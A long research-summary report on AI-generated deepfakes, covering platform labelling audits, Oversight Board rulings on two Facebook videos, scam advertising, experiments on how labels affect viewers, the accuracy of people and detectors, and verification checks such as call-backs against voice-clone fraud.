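In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had labelled 169 of the 516 AI posts it put on them. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Like the September upload test, both audits tested whether platforms recognise AI content from well-known tools.

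The research group AI Forensics looked instead at posts by other people. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined top search results for ordinary hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The group's *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 TikTok accounts that published AI content automatically and together had over 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Share labelled |
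|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts in ordinary search results | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| AI Forensics, August 2025 | AI posts by automated TikTok accounts | 45%, with under 1.4% labelled by TikTok itself |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Its own uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Its own uploads to five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
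| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes on public-risk subjects | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Their own uploads to four platforms | 61% |

The two 33% figures are not directly comparable, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing changed between October 2025 and August 2026. Indicator uploaded files that it knew to be synthetic and hadn't disguised, whereas Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for deepfakes whose makers may have removed the marks. The AI Forensics rates include harmless AI content and count hashtags and captions as disclosure, while Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only platform labels.

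In March, Instagram labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 images, which came from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. In September it labelled all five files from the same three companies. Five files is a very small sample, and Indicator found that even the device used for uploading affected the result, but a change that large most likely reflects a real improvement. Platforms also now apply a larger share of the labels themselves. TikTok applied almost none of the labels on the automated accounts in 2025, but in the 2026 audit creators applied only about 40% of the labels on TikTok and Instagram, and the platforms applied the rest.

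### The Oversight Board and two Facebook videos

The audits measure labelling in bulk, so they can't show how a platform handles a complaint about a single fake. The Oversight Board ruled on two such complaints on 17 September 2026.

The first concerned a short Facebook video, posted in November 2025, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. She had not said this. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the portrayal as realistic, although the sound didn't quite match her face. The councillor and another person both reported the video. Meta's systems didn't send it to a human reviewer, either then or when the two appealed. Meta considered the video properly only after the other person took the case to the board. It decided the video broke no rules and needed no AI label.

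Meta gives its reasons in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). It protects private adults, but not public figures, from "unwanted manipulated imagery". It read the councillor's supposed words as a claim about some refugees, which its hate speech rules allow. It also thought the video was meant to be funny and so unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), Meta confirmed that it hadn't penalised the user for not disclosing the use of AI.

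A majority of the board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees, but didn't think the deception alone would have justified removal. Judging by the majority's reasoning, if the fake councillor had instead announced an invented plan to close a library, the video would have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label, the stronger of Meta's labels.

One minority of the board thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views and wasn't hate speech. Another found the "High Risk" label too restrictive and preferred the milder "AI Info" label. A third would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice. This last argument has some force, since a label is a reasonable alternative to removal only if the platform applies it.

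The second video showed a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education about menstrual health. Someone had altered a news interview so that she appeared to say she held an official health post, exercise absurdly and give diet advice while eating junk food. Although she was a private person, the rule on manipulated imagery didn't help her because, as Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains, it doesn't cover fabricated conduct. The board ordered the video removed as bullying. It was part of a series mocking her, and some videos in the series had tens of millions of views.

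Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings but not the accompanying recommendations, to which it had 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, counts twelve recommendations. The board wants Meta to use the "High Risk" label more widely, show posts with that label to fewer people, punish accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and extend the protection of private people to cover invented words and actions.

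Meta cited the small audience for the councillor's video, about 5,000 views, as one reason for doing nothing. Audience size is a sensible way for a company to decide where to send its reviewers, but 5,000 viewers could include a fair share of the people who vote for a local politician. The councillor waited ten months for the order to remove the video. The board observes that local politicians and activists often lack the resources to fight a deepfake themselves.

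### Matching the faces of people who enrol

A platform can also search for a person's face, whether or not AI made the video. YouTube opened such a tool to some creators in October 2025. The creator supplies an identity document and a short selfie video. Software turns the face into a numerical template, compares it with new uploads and shows the creator any matches. The creator can then ask YouTube to remove a video, and YouTube decides whether to do so, considering exceptions such as parody. TikTok introduced its own tool for public figures in November 2026.

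Face matching leaves the decision to complain to the person depicted, who knows whether the video is false and whether she agreed to it. It also works on unmarked content from open-weight models. But a match only identifies the face, so someone still has to sort a popular creator's genuine interviews from the fakes. Face matching also misses fakes that copy only a person's voice.

Enrolment is the larger limitation. The platform has to collect sensitive biometric data, and the tool doesn't protect people who haven't signed up or don't qualify. A film star has staff who can review matches every morning, but the campaigner in the second Facebook video was a volunteer who had given a news interview. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, another decision from 2026, the Oversight Board asked Meta to strengthen protection for targets of sexualised deepfakes who aren't public figures, a group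 that a tool reserved for celebrities excludes.

Matching celebrities' faces is most useful to a platform in advertising, because scammers reuse a fairly small number of famous faces. Meta told Engadget that it was testing facial recognition against "celeb-bait" scams. If an advert looks suspicious and contains a famous face, Meta compares the face with the celebrity's profile pictures. It blocks the advert if the faces match and it confirms that the advert is a scam.

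### Scam advertising

A platform has its best chance of stopping a scam when the scam is an advert, because it can check the advertiser before running the advert and can delay the advert without silencing anyone's opinion. However, the platform earns money from every scam advert it runs.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. Scam adverts with clear signs of fraud alone brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw an estimated 15 billion of them a day. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents don't separate deepfakes from other scams, so these figures don't show how much Meta earned from synthetic deception.

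According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. Suppose its systems correctly estimate an 80% chance of fraud for each of 1,000 advertisers. Under the 95% rule, Meta avoids banning about 200 honest businesses but lets about 800 fraudsters keep advertising. Higher prices will deter some of the fraudsters, but Meta collects more from those who stay. Meta could instead pause all 1,000 advertisers until they prove their identities, which would delay the honest businesses without banning them.

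Requiring every advertiser to prove its identity seems to reduce scam adverts, at least locally. In December 2025 Reuters reported from further internal documents that scam adverts in Taiwan fell steeply after the government required verification, but that some of the blocked adverts then appeared in other countries. This displacement suggests that a country acting alone protects its own residents partly by shifting scams to other countries. Fraudsters can also get around verification by hijacking an honest company's account or paying someone else to register, and a verified advertiser can still lie.

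The Oversight Board has criticised Meta's enforcement here too. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough* reports the company's reply that it was "enforcing aggressively against scams" and that many of the board's claims were inaccurate. To settle the matter, a regulator or bank would need figures that platforms rarely publish, such as how many people saw an advert before its removal and how much the platform earned from it. Refunding that income to victims, or at least giving it up, would remove the platform's incentive to delay removing adverts.

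### Wrong labels and wrong removals

Platforms that label or remove more fakes will also label or remove more honest work. In 2024 Meta put a "Made with AI" label on photographs that photographers had only retouched, because the editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was harder to call false but less informative. Even if a news photographer appeals successfully, readers may already have dismissed a real event as fake.

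Satire poses a different problem because a platform may correctly identify a video as AI-made but misjudge whether anyone will believe it. Meta treated the councillor's video as comedy, but most of the board disagreed. The EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that Meta's threshold is too high and that content should carry an informative label whenever it has a reasonable chance of misleading a significant part of the public. A joke usually still works with a small notice that AI made it, so a label suits these uncertain cases better than removal.

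Short deadlines increase the pressure on platforms to remove content. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or synthetic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that the law has too few protections against bad-faith requests. If a platform risks a penalty for keeping an image too long but none for removing a lawful one, its safest choice is to remove whatever people report.

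Delay also does serious harm. In *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* (2024), the Oversight Board said that even a 48-hour wait for review can be damaging, and criticised Meta for automatically closing some appeals in such cases. It is better to hide a reported intimate image first and review it afterwards, because wrongly hiding a lawful picture for a day or two does less harm than leaving up a non-consensual one that strangers may copy and keep.

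The same policy would be dangerous for political content. A politician filmed taking a bribe could report the genuine video as a deepfake, and a face-matching tool would help him find every copy. An identity check would not show whether the video is real, because the face would be his in either case. A platform doesn't need to know whether an intimate image is genuine, because sharing it without consent is wrong either way. But the dispute over the bribery video is about whether it is genuine, so a platform should require some evidence from outside the video before removing it, and tell the uploader how to object.

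### Beyond the platform's reach

Moderators can't read messages in an end-to-end encrypted chat, because only the participants' devices can decode them. Moderators can still act on user reports and on signs such as a new account contacting hundreds of strangers. These may identify a scam operation, but they are of little use against a schoolboy who sends a sexual deepfake to six friends.

Removing a post doesn't remove its copies. Meta says it will act on identical content in the same context when technically possible, but that doesn't cover edited versions or copies on other networks. In a decision on a fake war video, the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta to use its own tools and others available across the industry against deceptive AI content that spreads between platforms. Shared fingerprints are one such tool. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults create a fingerprint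 of an intimate image on their own device. Only the fingerprint goes to participating companies, which can then block matching uploads. Sites that don't take part can still host the image.

When a fraudster deceives someone over a phone call or live video call, platforms have no post to remove. A platform may have hosted the public clip that the fraudster used to clone the voice, but that clip was genuine, so the platform had no reason to remove it.

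## What labels do to the people who see them

A platform could label every deepfake correctly and still fail to protect its users, because viewers have to notice the label, believe it, and set aside what they have just seen and heard. Audits of labelling rates can't measure whether viewers do this, so researchers show people fakes with and without labels and compare what they believe afterwards.

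### A confession that viewers know is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three preregistered experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting the data. In the first two, 175 and 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. In the third, 223 people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

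Some participants watched a deepfake, and in the second and third experiments others watched a real video of an actor performing the same script. Before watching, some read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group in the first two experiments watched a version where slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

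Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero is the sensible answer for someone who knows that the only evidence is fake. In the second experiment, participants who saw the deepfake gave an average rating of 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning. The control group averaged −0.29, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

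| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribery, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The video still influenced people who read the warning, only partly because some of them didn't believe it. In the first experiment, 52 people read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of them still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

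The study's main weakness is that the official in the video didn't exist. Participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a filmgoer can call a character a murderer while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, so fewer people might rely on a video they know is fake if it showed a real person.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. A deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced the accusation's effect, but people who saw the video with the warning still gave higher guilt ratings than people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning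 and this information together cut the effect only by about half, compared with an unlabelled video of a respected witness.

This may be because the warning discredits the accusation without identifying who drove the car, so people still blame the only suspect they have. If so, a label that explains what happened should work better than one that only marks the video as fake.

Warnings can also make people discount real evidence. The general reminder lowered guilt ratings for the real bribery confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it didn't make people significantly more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such reminders because they may encourage distrust of all video. A specific warning wrongly attached to the real confession cut the share of people who relied on it from 90% to 66%.

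### Small labels on social media posts

Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds. Social media labels are usually much easier to miss. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. Most participants saw a small banner below the image, and a control group saw no label.

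Every label lowered belief in the post's claim, but the effects were modest. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. If we picked at random one person who saw the label and one who didn't, the person who saw it would be the more sceptical about 54% of the time with an effect of 0.14 and about 59% with 0.34, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

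The plain "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, so learning that AI made it may not stop them.

The experiments measured stated intentions about a single post, and some participants admitted they hadn't noticed the banner at first. The effects could well be smaller in a busy feed. The experiments also took place in late 2023, when fewer people were familiar with AI images.

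More elaborate labels don't reliably solve the problem. *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,018 people in the Netherlands that compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes, which are corrections written by other users. Overall, the three did not differ significantly in effectiveness. Community notes worked best against a fake image about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views, but not against one about climate change.

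### Origin labels and harm labels

An origin label such as "made with AI" describes how someone made the content. A harm label such as "misleading" is a judgement about what the content may lead people to believe. Viewers often treat origin labels as if they were harm labels. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, people said that even the plain "AI-generated" label somewhat helped them tell whether the content was true. The label worked for this purpose because every image in the study was misleading, but many AI images on social media accompany true statements.

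In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic mixture of posts. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts each, divided equally between true and false claims and between AI-generated and human-made images. Labels raised the share of false claims with AI images that participants correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%.

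In the groups that saw labels, however, people were more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Two of the posts show how an origin label misfires:

- An AI-generated image accompanied the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*. An accurate AI label gives viewers a reason to doubt it.
- A real photograph accompanied the false claim that someone had seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl. It correctly has no AI label, and viewers may take that as reassurance.

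Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a sensitivity score on which zero means guessing. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general tendency to answer "true" or "false", those scores correspond to roughly 59% and 58% correct. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but a safeguard against misinformation should raise the score.

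Participants continued to rely on the labels when a third of the posts were mislabelled. A laboratory study may help explain why. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at faces. They found that responses varied with the label but showed no clear difference between real and AI-generated faces. The sample is small and brain activity doesn't measure belief, but viewers who can't see a difference have little basis for rejecting an inaccurate label.

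A harm label would suit the Chernobyl post better, because the claim is false however someone made the picture. But somebody has to check the claim first, which takes time and can go wrong. If a platform labels a real video of a politician taking a bribe "misleading", it helps him dismiss the evidence. If it puts the same label on an obvious AI-made parody, it accuses the satirist of deceiving people, when "made with AI" would be accurate.

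The effects of origin labels may also depend on the subject and audience. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated posts about food safety and disease, formatted like those on the Chinese network Weibo. An AI label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the opposite effect on false claims with AI images. Some readers may associate AI with scientific expertise, which could explain the difference. The conflict is a good reason to test a label on the kind of content it will accompany.

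### When a missing label looks like approval

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may assume that anything without one is genuine. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw six real photographs and six AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, the researchers labelled only three of the AI images, so the other three looked as if they had passed a check.

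The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. The extra trust is a benefit when an unlabelled image is a real photograph, but it helps the deceiver when the image is a fake that the platform missed.

How much this matters depends on how many fakes get labels. Suppose a platform labels a third of its deepfakes, as in the August audit of posts on public-risk subjects. By the German figures, perceived authenticity falls by 0.27 for that third and rises by about 0.054 for the rest. The average fall across all the deepfakes is about 0.054, a fifth of the fall if every one were labelled. If the platform labelled fewer than one in six, average belief in deepfakes would rise. This assumes that a missing label reassures people equally however rare labels are. That is probably too pessimistic,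 because people who seldom see labels have less reason to notice when one is missing.

### Persuasive arguments and damaged reputations

Labels seem to do even less against persuasive writing. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was, although more than nine in ten believed the label they saw.

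The label's wording may have softened the effect, because "expert AI" sounds more authoritative than "AI". Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, also points out that the texts were deliberately factual and logical, and that the data are from 2024. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found no significant effect on support for a policy, even though its labels made the text seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy.

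This may be rational, because an argument for paying athletes can be equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a video of a politician taking a bribe is supposed to be evidence that the bribe happened, and knowing that AI made the video should remove that evidence.

Yet a fake can damage someone's reputation even when viewers doubt it. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and colleagues report a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

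In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. Some participants then read a point-by-point fact-check. They believed the footage even less, but their opinions of the politicians didn't recover. Media literacy advice before the video had almost no measurable effect. Because both politicians are real, these results are harder to dismiss as judgements about characters in a story.

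The researchers contacted participants again after two days and three days after that, by which time the negative feelings had largely faded. That is reassuring about a single fake early in a campaign, but the effect of one released two days before a vote could still be present when people vote. Seeing the video twice also increased the damage among the Americans, and voters may see a popular fake many times. But the fakes didn't persuade people to adopt the extreme views in them.

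Both videos had small visual glitches and showed the politicians saying wildly uncharacteristic things. More people would initially believe a subtler fake made with current tools, so a fact-check might need to correct more people's beliefs.

### What honest creators lose

Creators who disclose that they used AI get less engagement. Carney and two colleagues at the University of Southern California studied TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight preregistered experiments. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less overall engagement than similar posts without one.

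This is compatible with the finding by Wittenberg and colleagues that an "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on people's willingness to like a post. Their surveys were too small to rule out a modest decline, and people don't always predict their own behaviour accurately.

The researchers found that the loss came from viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had put in less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI didn't explain it. A disclosure that made the human work visible reduced the loss, so a filmmaker might do better with "I wrote and edited this; AI made the backgrounds" than with "made with AI". Vague labels may also put viewers off, since Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that conflicting information can make viewers uncomfortable and lead them to avoid the content.

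A creator who expects 10,000 likes would lose about 700 to 800 by disclosing the use of AI, but would keep them by hiding it unless the platform notices. Rijsbosch and colleagues observe that this could discourage disclosure. Platforms have a similar incentive because they earn money from engagement. A researcher quoted by Copenhagen Business School says many AI labels are easy to overlook, which lets platforms meet transparency requirements without making users likely to notice the labels.

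Labels can also reduce trust. Half of the 18 people in focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said they would view an image more negatively if it had an AI label. A charity that uses an AI illustration to protect a victim's identity could therefore lose credibility by labeling it, even if everything in its report is true.

### Where a label can help

Labels are best suited to fake election videos, because these depend on people believing that an event took place and many viewers will see them on a screen with room for a warning. The label should be specific, appear before the video plays and, where possible, describe what really happened. Even with a label, the video will leave some viewers with a lower opinion of the candidate, so the platform should also limit how many people see it.

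A "made with AI" label is weak protection against a celebrity scam advert because honest advertisers also use AI. A notice that the celebrity never endorsed the investment would be much more useful, but a platform that knows this should block the advert. None of these experiments measured whether a label stops people from sending money.

The small effects of labels also strengthen the case for removal. In the example of the detector checking a million posts, if a warning prevents half the harm, removal does more good than a warning only when a deceptive post does at least about four times as much harm as a legitimate post does good. In the test by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels reduced the share of people fooled by false claims with AI images from 17.9% to 15.1%, or by about a sixth. If a warning prevents only a sixth of the harm, the threshold for removal falls to about 2.5.

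An ordinary phone call can't display a label, so labels can't help a mother who is listening to a cloned voice. A public campaign about voice cloning could warn her in advance, but the experiments with general warnings suggest it might also make people doubt real calls for help.

A label does little about a sexual image either, beyond stopping some viewers from thinking that the woman posed for it.

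## Verification by the person or firm being deceived

Someone who receives a suspicious call, picture or video can look and listen for signs of AI, or find out whether the claim it makes is true. For example, an accounts clerk who gets a video message from her chief executive asking for an urgent transfer can study his lips for bad synchronisation, or ring him and ask whether he wants the money sent. Better generators make signs of AI harder to detect but don't affect checking the claim.

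### How well people judge a file

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players heard one clip at a time and decided whether the speech was real or fake. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recorded speech in general. That is plausible, but the two games used different recordings, which may explain some of the drop. Players did worst on fakes from commercial voice services, catching 61.3% of them, and these services are among the easiest for a fraudster to use.

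A harder test gave a much lower figure. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark any passages that sounded artificial in 20 clips. The listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, although their average confidence in their answers was 71.5%. They also rated the synthetic voices as lower in quality, so they may have suspected more than they marked. But a clerk who feels uneasy about a voice and can't say why may still make the payment.

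For video, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking in public. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven recent generators, and wrongly called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake. They caught 70% to 75% of the fakes in two older collections. They called one open-weight generator's clips fake only 25.2% of the time, so they effectively couldn't tell them from genuine ones. Sound and more time might have helped, but most of the volunteers were students at technical universities, who probably know more about AI than the average viewer.

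At those rates, looking real is weak evidence that a video is genuine. If someone watches 1,000 clips and half are fake, 380 genuine clips and 237 fakes will look real to her, so a clip that looks real has a 38% chance of being fake.

Unlike the target of a fraud, people in these studies also knew that some items were fake. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a test in which people in the UK watched five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Among those who had a deepfake in their set but were not warned about it, 33% noticed something unusual, compared with 34% of those who saw only genuine videos. When the researchers warned a third group that at least one video was fake, 21.6% picked it out.

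### Detectors outside the laboratory

Software did better than people at recognising fake speech. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, but most of the fakes came from public research collections, and detectors tend to do best on that kind of material.

Deepfake detectors do much worse on fakes from real use. Researchers often measure detection with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Perfect detection is 100% and guessing is 50%. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of audio detectors fell by about 50% on deepfakes collected from social media and other real sources in 2024, leaving them close to guessing. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial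 system reached 90% accuracy on the same collection. Live phone calls are harder still, because most audio detectors need the whole recording before they can analyse it.

The same drop appears with images. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Their catch rates were between 21 and 70 percentage points lower than on eight earlier test sets. Small edits are especially hard to detect. For one of the images, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a real photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had gone. Most of that picture is genuine, so a detector has little to find, but an inspector could check for the hazard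 by visiting the site.

General-purpose AI models did better than the specialised detectors, catching 52% of the fakes on average. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% with a false-alarm rate below 2%. In other tests, however, most chatbots failed to recognise fake election images. One advantage of general-purpose models is that they can use facts about the world to check what a picture claims to show. When Yu and colleagues gave the Kimi K3 model a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, it flagged the picture partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 judged only the file and accepted it because the lighting and terrain looked right.

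Shykula and colleagues found a similar fall with video. One detector's AUC went from 94.3% on an older collection to 49.8% on the new fakes, and the best of the nine detectors reached only 69.7%. Training on newer fakes can help. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one recent generator, its AUC was at least 93.1% on three commercial generators not included in the retraining data. But when they retrained it on videos from a different generator, its average score fell. A firm that buys a detector should ask when the vendor last retrained it, and test it on recent fakes of the kind it expects to receive.

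*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people consistently outperformed automated detectors on fake videos, the opposite of the result for speech. The table shows how much the balance between missed fakes and false alarms varies.

| Who judged | Material | Fakes caught | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players of a listening game (Müller and Choong) | Speech | 71% | 64% |
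| Volunteers (Shykula and colleagues) | Silent video | 53% | 76% |
| Ten specialised detectors, average (Yu and colleagues) | Images from real use | 28% | 88% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models, average (Yu and colleagues) | Images from real use | 52% | 94% |

The studies used different fakes, so comparing the rows doesn't show whether people or machines do better. None of the figures would justify sending a large payment just because a voice or face seemed genuine.

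### What training adds

Short training can help people tell AI-generated images from real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on common signs of AI, such as waxy skin and impossible objects, and then judged 40 more. Training raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, from 72%.

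Most of the gain came from real photographs, which the analysts became less likely to call fake. Their accuracy on real photographs rose by about 14 points, though with so few analysts the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 28. The 4-point rise on AI images was too small to distinguish from chance. Fewer false alarms are still useful, since earlier training often made people suspicious of everything, but this training wouldn't stop many more fakes.

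Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, had more success helping people spot fakes. Among 1,112 Americans, those without training caught 61% of fake images, and those who had just seen illustrated examples of typical errors in fakes caught 74%. Two weeks later the 13-point advantage had shrunk to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. In a second study it shrank from 13 points to 9 and remained significant. Practice with right-or-wrong feedback alone didn't help immediately after training in either study.

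Lessons in spotting fakes also go out of date, because developers fix the errors that trainers teach people to look for. An employer with an hour for training would probably do better to have staff spend most of it practising how to ring back and refuse a senior caller.

### Ways to check the claim

The basic check on a payment request is a call-back. The recipient ends the conversation and rings the supposed requester on a number that was on file before the request arrived. A number in the message is useless, because a fraudster who wrote the message will answer it.

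This separate-channel check works however good the fake is. A perfect clone of the chief executive's voice may fool the clerk on the incoming call, but it can't make the real chief executive confirm a transfer she never requested. To defeat the check, the fraudster has to take over the second channel, deceive the person at the other end or persuade the clerk not to call. A better voice model helps only with persuading the clerk. The check also stops impostors who don't use AI.

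A firm can require a second person to approve a payment before sending it. The second approver should check the request separately rather than rely on the first employee's account of the call. If each approver would miss 20% of frauds when checking alone and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but 20% still do if the second simply trusts the first.

Families can agree on a phrase that they never post online or send to anyone else. A criminal can copy a daughter's voice from her videos, but the videos don't reveal the phrase. A phrase is less dependable than a call-back, since a frightened relative may forget to ask for it and a criminal can invent a reason why the daughter can't speak. If the caller doesn't give the phrase, the relative should hang up and ring the daughter. Even a correct phrase calls for some caution if anyone might have overheard it.

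A payment delay gives people time to do these things. A hold until the next morning would probably have saved Deborah Del Mastro's money, because the fake kidnapping call deceived her for only about five hours.

Claims about public events need a different check, because there may be no obvious person to call. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated image showed serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had examined the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The inspection established whether the bridge was damaged without anyone having to decide whether the picture was real. Stopping the trains was a reasonable precaution, but someone already near the bridge might have been able to check it sooner.

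Members of the public usually have to rely on other people's reports, and those reports must be independent of the original picture. Wu and colleagues warn that image generators can now keep the same people and objects consistent across several pictures, so three matching images of an explosion may all come from one user. Ten websites that repeat the same post aren't independent sources either. Kamali and colleagues cite a finding by Aslett and others that searching online to verify a false story can make people more likely to believe it. It would be more useful to look for a reporter at the scene or a statement on the official body's own website.

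### How fraudsters get round a check

The £20 million video-call fraud that Ofcom cites shows that a convincing fake can overcome a well-founded suspicion. According to CNN's reports in 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from his company's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected phishing. He put his doubts aside and sent the money after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues looked and sounded right. The company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, lost about $25 million. The worker discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

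The fraudsters had arranged the video call that felt like a second check. They had also faked all the familiar faces on it, so seeing several of them added no independent evidence.

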